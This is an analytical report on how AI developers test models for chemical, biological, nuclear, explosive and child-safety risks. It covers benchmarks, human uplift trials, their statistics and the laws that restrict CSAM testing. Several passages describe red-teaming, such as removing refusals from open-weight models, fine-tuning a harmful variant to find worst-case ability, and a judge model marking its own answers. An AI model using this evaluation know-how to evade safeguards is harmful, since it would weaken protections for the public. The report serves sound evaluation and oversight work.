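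BioTIER also covers biology, and SecureBio supplies it on request. Reflection AI used a version with 398 dangerous requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous requests and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. Of the 12 other open-weight models, only Muse Glimmer (77.1%) and gpt-oss-120b (61.3%) refused more than 36% of the dangerous requests.

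### Private questions with expert marking schemes

Developers commission their own tests for questions central to making a weapon. Meta's 44 tasks on the points where an attacker would get stuck are unusually well documented. Meta ran them on isolated computers and could use only open-weight models as comparisons, because testing another company's hosted model would have meant giving that company the questions.

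A language model, not an expert, applied each marking scheme, marking up to ten answers per task. For consistency, Meta used the same judge throughout, a model it calls OSS Model A. That model was also under test, so it marked its own answers, and its marks put it almost level with Muse Spark. The result could still be right, since a detailed marking scheme leaves less room for favouritism. But Meta reports no check of the judge's marks against human ones, and outsiders can't make one without seeing the questions.

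Meta acknowledges other weaknesses. The experts had listed "critical failures", mistakes that would ruin an attempt however good the rest of the answer was, but they disagreed so much about what counted as one that Meta left these failures out of the results. The experts also disagreed about how to design the tasks and what score would amount to real help. In addition to the 50% threshold for "possibly enabling", Meta set a 70% threshold for "likely enabling". A different group of consultants then read some of the answers and agreed that the model could lower barriers for an attacker. The tests allowed no tools, so a model with internet access could do better.

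SecureBio's World-Class Biology is a less hazardous test of the same general kind, and developers can get it. It has 96 questions about research problems, and models answer in their own words. Reflection AI had three language models compare each answer with an expert's explanation and marking scheme. Beam got 37.9% right, while a score of 14% beats the average biologist with a doctorate. Several developers have the questions, so someone other than the developer making the claim could repeat the result.

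### The dispute over what the scores mean

The usual objection to all these tests is that a lack of materials, equipment, practical skill or a way to avoid the police stops most people from building a weapon, rather than a lack of knowledge. Li and colleagues argue similarly that a chemical attacker can't order from the large suppliers and has to work outside a regulated laboratory, where reactions that need careful control are much harder to carry out. A model can pass a written test without helping with any of this. Reflection AI uses the objection in its own favour, citing "real-world barriers to misuse" among the reasons for its low biological rating.

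Knight and colleagues call WMDP and the VCT crucial for monitoring dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses), but object that the questions aren't malicious requests and that a model might be right to answer them. On this view, a high score indicates a good biology assistant, and the danger depends on how the model responds to someone trying to misuse it. This is a reasonable view of a hosted model, but it is less convincing for open weights because users can remove the refusals.

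Those who rely on the tests reply that they measure a necessary part of the danger. Meta describes the abilities behind its scores as prerequisites for real work with harmful agents. Li and colleagues also checked their proxy, WMDP, against a private test of 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored similarly on the public and private questions, and both scores fell when the researchers erased dangerous knowledge from the models. This is good evidence that WMDP tracks more hazardous knowledge than its public questions contain, but not that either set tracks the ability to make anything, because the private questions were also multiple-choice.

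Troubleshooting tests only partly answer the objection about practical skill. They concern practical problems, but the question writers have already described each problem clearly and listed the possible answers. A novice in a lab has to notice what went wrong before asking about it.

Beam's results suggest that a model can answer questions well and still be poor at carrying out tasks, even when the work is done at a computer. Beam came first of 13 open-weight models on the HPCT and tied for third on the VCT. Reflection AI also gave the models two tasks from SecureBio's ABC-Bench, in which they use software to design DNA sequences over many steps, and Beam's average score ranked eleventh on both. Each task has only ten sequences, so the ranking is rough, but the gap between Beam's rankings on the written tests and on these tasks is large.

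Test scores don't determine the risk rating either. Muse Spark scored 55.7% on the HPCT and 49.7% on the VCT, and Meta rated it high risk before safeguards, partly because it scored so far above the human experts. Beam scored 61% and 52%, and Reflection AI rated its biological risk "Limited". The companies may have used different versions of the tests, and Meta also had evidence from its 44 private tasks. But the main reason the ratings differ is that Meta asked whether the model could substantially contribute to an attack, while Reflection AI asked whether it would add to what comparable open-weight models already offer. All 13 models Reflection AI tested beat the experts' score on the HPCT, so by its standard a model can be far better than a virologist at these questions and still count as no worse than its rivals.

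A high score on any of these tests is a reason to run more realistic ones, because the score alone doesn't establish whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### Radiological, nuclear and explosive risk

Despite its name, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy has no nuclear or radiological section. Public tests avoid the subject in large part because of secrecy law. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about how to design and make nuclear weapons. The government interprets the Act as covering this information from the moment anyone creates it, even a private person with no access to official secrets, until officials declassify it.

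The secrecy of weapon design information makes a public capability test almost impossible to write. A marking scheme that separated right answers from wrong ones would reveal that information. Even marking a model's answers one by one could show readers which of its guesses were true. People without a security clearance can write questions from open sources, but they can't find out how close those questions come to the secret information that matters.

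Governments can do the testing themselves. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude 4 that it runs no nuclear or radiological tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear arsenal, tests the company's models and gives it only high-level results and guidance, which Anthropic doesn't publish. Claude is a hosted model, but an agency could test an open-weight model without the developer's help by downloading the weights and running them on a classified computer. Readers of the model card wouldn't learn the results unless the agency published them.

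In its 2025 technical report on the hosted model Gemini 2.5, Google describes open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, ranging from what a layperson might ask to what only an experienced specialist could answer. Experts judged the answers for accuracy, completeness and practical use. They found some precise and potentially actionable, but the model didn't consistently help with every key stage. Google gives no score for these questions. It says that it ran no open-ended assessment for chemistry and that outside testers covered the subject. Its own chemical evidence came from multiple-choice questions, including WMDP.

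Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, depend less on classified physics than nuclear weapons do, so secrecy law does less to justify the lack of public tests. FORTRESS combines radiological and nuclear prompts in one group of 47, all based on unclassified information. An outsider can use these prompts to check whether a model refuses, but not to measure its knowledge of the subject.

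FORTRESS has 65 public prompts on explosives, more than on any other CBRNE hazard, yet OpenAI, Meta and Reflection AI all leave explosives out of the catastrophic-risk categories they rate in their reports. Those categories cover very large attacks, and conventional explosives usually do less damage than a pandemic. Much of the basic information about explosives has also been public for a long time, which makes uplift hard to show. Developers therefore tend to treat explosives under their content policies, alongside other requests the model should decline, and to test models on them by counting refusals.

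WMDP's chemistry questions are the one partial exception, because Li and colleagues included explosives when they planned them. A chemistry score therefore reflects some knowledge of explosives, but neither Meta nor Reflection AI reports scores on the explosives questions separately.

### Tests by hazard and access

The table places the tests by who can obtain them. "Capability" and "refusal" show what each one measures.

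| Hazard | Public | Controlled | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | WMDP chemistry (capability); 37 FORTRESS prompts (refusal) | None described above | Meta's 15 chemical tasks (capability) |
| Biological | WMDP biology and ProtocolQA (capability); 30 FORTRESS prompts (refusal) | VCT, MBCT, HPCT, World-Class Biology and ABC-Bench (capability); BioTIER (refusal) | Meta's 16 biological tasks and Google's open-ended questions (capability) |
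| Radiological and nuclear | 47 FORTRESS prompts (refusal) | None described above | US government tests of Anthropic's models; Google's open-ended questions (capability) |
| Explosive | 65 FORTRESS prompts (refusal); part of WMDP chemistry (capability) | None described above | None described above |

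## Human uplift studies

In an uplift study, researchers give a model to some participants, withhold it from others, and compare how well each group does, whereas a question set tests the model on its own. An uplift study is the most direct evidence a developer can offer that a model adds no significant risk, but it is slow and expensive, and outsiders can rarely repeat it.

### How researchers run them

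Researchers first recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about. These are usually novices with a little scientific education, since experts may not need the model and people with no training may be unable to use its answers. The researchers then assign each person to a model group, with access to the model and the internet, or a control group, with access to the internet alone. They should assign people at random, because if more motivated or capable people end up in the model group, the researchers will attribute those people's better results to the model.

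All participants in a human uplift study attempt the same task. Researchers can't ask them to build a weapon, so they ask for either a written attack plan or harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. A plan can cover a whole attack, but the study doesn't test whether it would work. Laboratory work shows what people can do in practice, but only with harmless materials and for part of the process.

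Graders mark the results without knowing who had the model, because someone who expects the model to help may mark its users generously. Finally, the researchers compare the groups. If p_M is the share of people who succeed with the model and p_C the share who succeed without it, then

Absolute uplift = p_M − p_C

Relative uplift = p_M / p_C

A developer who reports only absolute or only relative uplift, without the two success rates, can make the same result look alarming or trivial. A rise from 1% to 3% is an absolute uplift of two percentage points and a relative uplift of 3. A rise from 60% to 62% is also two points, but the relative uplift is only 1.03. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026),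 a study of biology tasks done on a computer. That ratio would fit a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%.

### Meta's exercise for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a chemical and biological uplift exercise that Meta ran for Llama 3. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience. The control teams had only the internet, and the rest also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code, and a collection of hundreds of relevant scientific papers.

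Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each plan for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and chance of success. To reduce individual bias, they compared and revised their judgements through a Delphi process. Meta found "no significant uplift" overall, for either model size, or for either kind of weapon. It concluded there was a low risk that releasing the models would increase the danger of such attacks.

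Meta disclosed far more about this Llama 3 exercise than it did about testing in the Llama 4 card, which names no tests. But it doesn't give the number of teams, their scores or any measure of uncertainty, although the same paper gives the number of volunteers (62) in a separate cyber uplift study. Meta also doesn't say whether the Llama 3 models in the exercise still refused harmful requests. Such refusals could have hidden some of the uplift.

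Other early studies reached similar conclusions. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the first few studies, reports that every one with an internet-only comparison found a non-significant increase in risk. These studies were small. The one by the research organisation RAND, for instance, had 45 participants.

### The 527-person planning study

Amazon's Nova Responsible AI team ran a much larger planning exercise with Nemesys Insights, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the model only as a pre-release frontier model, and the participants knew it by a false name.

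The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants. The group sizes they report add up to 531, a difference they don't explain. For three of the four kinds of weapon, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the subject. The nuclear group needed no scientific background, because its scenario was about acquiring and smuggling material.

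The study had three groups. One wrote plans without the model. Another did the same, then revised its plans with the model on a second day. The third had the model from the start. This let the researchers measure whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve an existing one. The second measurement is weaker because no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from the four extra hours of work.

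Sixty-seven experts graded the plans, and each plan received four to six ratings. Staff removed phrases that would have revealed the model's help. Gupta and colleagues call their study a randomised trial in a table comparing it with earlier studies, but they describe the assignment to groups only as an attempt to balance participants' experience with language models.

The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, was at least 10% of the rating scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Of the biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological plans, only the radiological ones met this standard. The chemical plans improved in their operational parts when people revised them, but not in their science.

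Such a strict rule protects against false alarms, but each extra condition makes the test more likely to miss a real danger, which is usually the worse mistake in safety testing. The radiological result is also less clear than the rating suggests. The researchers report a significant gain in radiological plans written from scratch, but their rule also requires a significant gain in revised plans.

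The experts also judged the model's instructions to be as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate in 69% of the chemical cases, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. In chemistry, the model often gave expert-level instruction, yet the novices' plans were not materially better. This is direct evidence that testing a model's own performance is a poor substitute for measuring what people do with it.

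The experts' estimates of success also call for caution, because they are probably too high to take as real probabilities. The experts gave the model-assisted radiological plans an average 21% chance of causing mass casualties, but none of the 42 radiological plots in the database of past attacks that Gupta and colleagues used caused 100 or more casualties. A plan that a novice wrote in a day or two is unlikely to do so much better. The estimates can still show which group wrote better plans.

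After the study, the developer trained the model further to address the radiological problem and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the model fell below the thresholds in a retest, but they give no figures for the retest. For an open-weight model, the first result would matter more, since users may be able to undo the training and remove the filter.

### The laboratory trial

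*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. From June to August 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could combine them into anything dangerous.

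The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The 77 people in the model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The 76 in the control group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked language models, including the AI summaries in search results.

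The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The model group did slightly worse, with an absolute uplift of −1.4 percentage points and a relative uplift of 0.79, but chance easily explains the difference.

The other results were more favourable to the models. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that assistance multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the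 main result.

The participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although much of the work depended on judging by eye. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones could give more help.

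### What difference the trial could detect

The power of a study is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For two equal groups, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_C(1 − p_C) + p_M(1 − p_M)] / (p_M − p_C)²

Here z_α is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. The control group's success rate, p_C, was 0.066. Suppose that the models had raised it by 15.5 points, so that p_M was 0.221. Then

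(1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84

0.066 × 0.934 + 0.221 × 0.779 = 0.234

n = 7.84 × 0.234 / 0.155² ≈ 76

With about 76 people in each group of the trial, researchers could reliably detect only a rise of roughly 15 percentage points, from about one person in 15 succeeding to more than one in five. Testing only for improvement lowers that threshold to about 13 points, but the researchers used an exact test, which is stricter when few people succeed and brings the threshold back to about 15.

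Detecting smaller effects requires far more people. By the same formula, detecting a rise of five percentage points would require about 515 people in each group, even though that rise would almost double the success rate.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. With groups of 75, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers later calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

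After a trial, the confidence interval is more useful than the power because it gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. For the main result, the 95% interval runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points. This is good evidence against a rise of 15 points, but a rise of six or seven points, which would double the success rate, remains possible.

### Reading "no significant uplift" in a model card

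Suppose a developer gives a model to ten people and only the internet to ten others. Four succeed with the model and one without it, a difference of 30 percentage points. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 15% of the time. That is well above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the developer can truthfully report "no significant uplift".

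The phrase is therefore close to meaningless without the size of the groups and an interval. Running a smaller study also makes it easier for a developer to use the phrase. With the numbers, a reader can see which increases the study makes unlikely and decide whether the others are tolerable. A two-point rise in the success rate may not matter for a task thousands of people can already do, but could matter a great deal if success means a pandemic.

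Meta says it ran a power analysis before the Llama 3 exercise to make sure it had enough participants. This is good practice, but Meta doesn't state what effect size it planned to detect. The laboratory trial also shows that a power analysis can fail badly if researchers misjudge how hard the task is.

Small studies can also mislead in the other direction. According to the comparison table by Gupta and colleagues, Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times for its hosted model Claude Opus 4, with eight to ten people in each condition. In groups that small, one or two unusually able participants can change the ratio considerably.

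### What outsiders can check and repeat

The table compares what the three main studies disclose.

| | Llama 3 exercise | Amazon planning study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named | Yes | No | Yes |
| Size of each group | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public registration of the plan | None mentioned | None mentioned | Yes |
| Confidence interval | No | No | Yes |
| Analysis code | No | No | Yes |

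An outsider can check much of the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues registered their design before the participants started and their full statistical plan before learning who had been in which group, so a reader can compare both with the paper to find the changes. The researchers disclose and explain two changes. They replaced their original statistical test because so few people had succeeded, and after the study, while still blind to the groups, they lowered the standard for success in one task. They also assigned people to groups using a public source of random numbers at times set in advance, so an outsider can check that nobody tampered with the draw. Anyone can recalculate the main result from the four counts.

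Planning exercises are harder to check because researchers can't publish the attack plans. They could publish anonymised grades, listing each plan's group, its scores and a code for each grader. Outsiders could then recalculate the averages and intervals and see how often the graders disagreed, but they still couldn't tell whether a plan deserved its grade. Neither Meta nor Gupta and colleagues published such a file, though Gupta and colleagues did print their rating scales and part of the instructions to graders.

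Repeating these studies would be difficult. The laboratory trial paid participants for more than 22,000 hours, with an average of 37 sessions each, and also needed staff, equipment and materials. The researchers needed a suitable laboratory, approval from an ethics board, and advisers who could judge whether the results were safe to publish. Anyone who repeated the Amazon study would have to find dozens of weapons and security experts and secure the hundreds of new attack plans it would produce. Outsiders could not repeat it exactly because the model is unnamed.

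The Llama 3 weights are still available, so a well-funded group could give new participants the same model that Meta tested. But it could not recreate the 2024 control group, because search engines now answer many questions with AI and novices have had more practice with language models. A new study could therefore find a different uplift even if Meta reported its own result accurately.

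## Child-safety tests and the laws that restrict them

Criminal law is the obstacle to repeating some child-safety tests, whereas the main obstacle to repeating an uplift study is money. An image generator that fails one of these child-safety tests produces images that are illegal to make or keep. Other child-safety tests are legal, so a reader first has to know what a developer means by "child safety".

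### Two meanings of child safety

Developers use "child safety" to cover two risks. One is that somebody uses a model to exploit children sexually, by making child sexual abuse material (CSAM), writing sexualised text about minors, or getting help with grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. The other is that a child uses the model and comes to harm, such as through sexual content or encouragement to self-harm. The Indian Express article *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) covers both, reporting on OpenAI's tools against abuse images and on a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds, which the company launched in August 2026.

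A model can do well on tests for sexualised content about minors and badly on tests of how it responds to child users. It may refuse every request for sexualised stories about minors and still give a 12-year-old advice on extreme dieting. Counting refusals can mislead in both kinds of test. A parent who asks how groomers approach children and a 13-year-old who asks about puberty both need useful answers, but a crude test would count both refusals as successes.

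Suppose a developer writes in a model card that it "evaluated the model for child safety and found the risk to be low". An outsider then writes 200 questions that a child might ask, and the model handles many of them badly. The developer can reply that it was testing for sexual exploitation. If the outsider had tested for exploitation, the developer could have said it was testing how the model responds to children. No result can therefore contradict or confirm the claim. Llama 4's child-safety paragraph has this problem, since Meta defines the risk only as "outputs resulting in Child Safety risks".

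A claim that outsiders could check would specify the harm, the kind of user the testers had in mind, and whether the model was producing text, images or video. The type of output largely determines whether anyone else can lawfully repeat the test.

### US federal law

Knowingly possessing CSAM is a federal crime in the United States, and AI-generated images can count even if the child depicted doesn't exist. Orrick's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2024), a law firm's guide for companies, describes one prohibition on images "indistinguishable" from a real minor engaged in sexual conduct and another on depictions of any kind, including drawings and cartoons, that are obscene or lack serious artistic value.

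In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on child pornography made without real children. According to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, the later statute, section 1466A, survives that decision because it covers only material that is legally obscene. Pfefferkorn, in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, likewise treats wholly virtual images as protected speech unless they are obscene.

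Testers can't rely much on this distinction, because nobody knows beforehand exactly what an image generator will produce. The image may resemble a real child, and a court decides only afterwards whether it is obscene.

In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors charged a man under section 1466A with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, to generate obscene images of fictional minors. In 2025 the judge let the production charge go ahead but dismissed a possession charge, because a Supreme Court decision protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The dismissal would hardly help a company's testers, who work in an office and produce the images as well as possessing them.

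These statutes have no exception for safety testing. A person who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police has a defence to possession, but not to production. A team that runs hundreds of prompts against a weak image generator would soon have too many images to qualify. Federal law punishes attempts too, so in theory even a prompt that the model refuses could be an offence.

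A prosecutor is very unlikely to charge a company's safety team for honest testing. But production under section 1466A carries a minimum of five years in prison, and few company lawyers would approve a test that depends on a prosecutor choosing not to bring charges. Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, says in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that red-teamers, unlike the people they imitate, work "with one hand tied behind their backs". Arkansas has exempted adversarial testing from its own possession law, but a state exemption doesn't protect anyone from federal charges.

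She wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a law protecting developers who test responsibly. According to Newser, she compares the situation to computer security, where the Justice Department didn't move to protect good-faith researchers until 2022, after major Russian hacks. That protection was a policy on whom to charge that a later administration can withdraw, so a statute would give testers more certainty.

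OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes that states adopt both a good-faith safe harbour and clearer liability for attempts. A state that adopted only the clearer liability would make testing riskier, because a red-teamer's prompt looks just like an attempt.

These legal restrictions matter much less for models that produce only text, such as Llama 4, Muse Glimmer and gpt-oss. The federal definitions of CSAM cover only visual depictions, although obscenity law can still apply to text. US testers can therefore usually ask these models for prohibited writing with far less legal risk than they would face with an image generator. The exception is a test that shows the model abuse images, because the tester would have to possess them. When Meta extended its child-safety benchmarks for Llama 4 to prompts with several images, it presumably used lawful ones, which are a weaker substitute for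 what an offender would upload.

### The British scheme for authorised testers

UK law already bans making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM. In November 2025 the government announced that "authorised testers", including technology companies and child-protection charities, would be able to check before release whether models can generate it, as the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies were "legally blocked, or face[d] significant legal risk" if they tested for this ability, and so could not find out when their safeguards failed.

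Under the scheme, the Secretary of State can make regulations that give authorised people a defence to the relevant offences while they test. The defence extends to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It covers tests of both general-purpose models and tools built for abuse. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, change or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. They can also make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

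Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but ministers can then choose the testers without further votes. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the Scottish Government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice asked for the defence to apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland too.

The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026), but testing did not start then. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes the testing defence as a "delegated power", which means that Parliament has allowed ministers to create the defence but has not created it. As of November 2026 ministers appear not to have made the regulations, and no tester can rely on the defence until they do. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act*, a law firm's briefing for police forces, noted in July that several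 parts of the Act still depended on further regulations. A developer who now claimed to have used an authorised British tester would need to say which regulations authorised the tester.

Section 72 of the same Act, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), creates an offence that could affect tests on altered weights. Making or adapting something to create child sexual abuse images, or possessing or supplying such a thing, will carry up to five years in prison. The section was not yet in force in August 2026. The government says the section is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse and won't criminalise AI developers.

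OpenAI trained a harmful version of gpt-oss and tested it to find the worst the model could do in biology. Doing the same with an open-weight image generator would mean adapting it to create child abuse images, which is how the Act defines the offence. A tester could argue in defence that the purpose was to prevent crime, but would have to prove it in court. Outsiders therefore can't run the kind of test that reveals most about an open-weight model for child abuse images without legal risk.

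British law also restricts some text. It is an offence to possess an item containing "advice or guidance about abusing children sexually", so a tester who gets a language model to write such advice and keeps the answer as evidence may be taking a legal risk. The Act widens this offence to cover guides to making AI-generated images.

Naming authorised testers has an advantage over a general good-faith defence, which offenders would also claim. But it limits who can check a developer's work, as does SecureBio's control of its biology tests.

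### Lawful substitutes

*How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry association, calls for tests that imitate how offenders behave "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries". These two aims often conflict for image generators. Testers who can't ask an image generator for the illegal output can collect indirect evidence, while those who test language models have more direct methods.

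| Method | What a good result supports | What it leaves open | Can outsiders repeat it on published weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal test on text prompts | The model as released declines such requests | What it can do once somebody removes the refusals | Yes, if the prompts are public and the model produces only text |
| Automatic grading of answers | The model rarely produces prohibited text | The grader's own errors | Yes, with the same grader and settings |
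| Separate tests of component abilities | The model lacks something it would need to make CSAM | Whether a model with every component can combine them | Yes, with lawful components |
| Hash-matching of training data | The data contained no known CSAM, or the developer removed it | New material, and abilities learned from lawful data | No, unless the developer shares the data |
| Test by a body allowed to handle CSAM | Whatever that body confirms | Anything outside its test | Rarely |

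The simplest substitute is a refusal test, in which the tester sends a language model written requests for prohibited help and counts how many it declines. This test has the same weakness on open-weight models as refusal tests for weapons. Running it on an image generator is also legally risky, because each failure to refuse may create an illegal image.

Most public benchmarks with "child" or "minor" in their description test whether models protect child users. MinorBench, from 2025, has 299 questions that a model should decline when a child asks them. The MinorBench paper tested six language models under several system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and found large differences in how well they met this standard. Two other 2025 benchmarks are Safe-Child-LLM, which has 200 prompts, and SproutBench, which has 1,283 and covers three age groups. None of these three benchmarks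 can confirm that a developer tested for sexual exploitation. MLCommons, an industry consortium, includes child sexual exploitation among the 12 hazards in its AILuminate benchmark but publishes only a sample of the prompts.

The reasons for keeping weapons test questions private also apply to child-exploitation prompts. But without a standard set of prompts, two honest testers may get different refusal rates from the same weights.

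Large child-safety tests need automatic grading, partly because reading thousands of the answers is distressing. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an open-weight classifier that judges text against a written policy. An outside tester could write one policy for exploitation and another for child users, and publish both with the results. OpenAI tested the classifier against several policies at once and counted its answer as correct only if every label was right.

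A classifier's errors can easily swamp a rare problem. Let p be the true share of answers that break the policy, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. Then

Share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose that 1% of answers really break the policy, and that the classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the acceptable ones. The share flagged is

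0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0288

The tester would report about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and fewer than a third of the flagged answers would be real failures. If the developer also publishes s and f, a reader can work backwards:

p = (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01

A reader can't do this with the flagged share alone. Automatic grading also doesn't solve the legal problem for images, because the generator has to make the image before the classifier can examine it.

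For image generators, testers can instead check component abilities by lawfully testing whether a model can depict adult nudity and, separately, whether it can depict children in ordinary scenes. If it can't produce nudity, the released version probably can't produce most CSAM. If it can do both, it may be able to combine them, since image generators routinely combine things they have never seen together. A cautious developer would treat such a model as capable, although the test doesn't prove it. Component tests are less useful for language models, because the ability to write fluently is most of what producing harmful text requires.

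Some organisations are allowed to handle real child-abuse images. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports of online abuse in the United States, and the Internet Watch Foundation does similar work in Britain. They can test detection tools on real cases and verify what a developer finds in its data, but their permission to handle abuse images doesn't automatically allow them to make new ones with a model. If a model card names such an organisation, a reader can ask it to confirm its role, although the details may have to stay confidential.

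### LAION-5B and claims about filtered data

Many child-safety claims concern training data. Filtering this data usually starts with hash-matching, which turns each image into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images, so nobody has to look at the pictures. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists several sources of these fingerprints, including an NCMEC list for AI-generated material and an Internet Watch Foundation service for small companies. Hash-matching can't find new abuse images, so developers also use classifiers that estimate whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse. Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, offers a classifier that looks for text likely to teach a model harmful behaviour.

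The best-known failure of filtering involved LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.85 billion image links with captions. Developers used parts of it to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled it, had tried to remove illegal images automatically. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which reported 3,226 suspected CSAM entries. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them.

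The suspected entries were about one in 1.8 million, so an auditor checking a random sample of 10,000 images would almost certainly have missed them all. Thiel found them by using the dataset's own safety scores to choose likely candidates, then comparing those with known material. He considered his total an undercount, partly because many of the links no longer worked. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 issued a cleaned version without 2,236 suspect links, but this did not change the models people had already trained and downloaded.

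Thiel could do this work because LAION had published its list of links. Developers of open-weight models rarely publish their data, so for Llama 4, whose card mentions "data filtering" and public posts from Instagram and Facebook, the same check is impossible. An auditor would need confidential access to:

- a complete record of the images that went into training, with fingerprints,
- the hash lists, classifiers and cut-off scores that the developer used, with the date of each scan,
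- the number of matches, and evidence that the developer removed them and reported them where the law required,
- something that ties the cleaned dataset to the training run, such as a checksum in the training log.

The auditor would also want to run a newer hash list over the data, because investigators identify more abuse images every year. It is easy to forget to check that the developer trained on the cleaned dataset and not on an older copy.

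Even a successful audit would show only what the model was trained on. Tech Policy Press points out that clean training data may not stop a model from creating CSAM, because the model may combine lawful material into something illegal. Finding CSAM in the data is also weak evidence that the model can produce it, since a few thousand such images among billions may add little to what a model can do. Their presence is still a serious failure, because the images show real victims and are illegal to hold.

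### OpenAI's image-classifier card

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that scores images for signs of abuse and flags those that may be AI-generated. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that vetted organisations can use it without charge through OpenAI's servers. The classifier is relevant here because OpenAI published a model card with results measured on material that almost nobody else may lawfully hold, although it isn't an open-weight model and it assesses images rather than creating them.

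In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcome the model card for OpenAI's CSAM classifier as the first of its kind. Their co-author Margaret Mitchell led the original proposal for model cards. They report that the card describes the classifier's design, intended use, categories and data, and gives detailed figures on the trade-off between precision (the share of flagged images that are CSAM) and recall (the share of all the CSAM that the classifier flags). Lowering the score needed for a flag usually raises recall and lowers precision. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on controlled data from past cases through a partnership with NCMEC.

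The card also gives results by estimated age, race and sex, which show an alarming racial gap. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported, so its miss rate for Black children was two and a half to four times as high. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for disclosing this and say it should now investigate the cause and show improvement. Nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better, because their makers publish no such cards.

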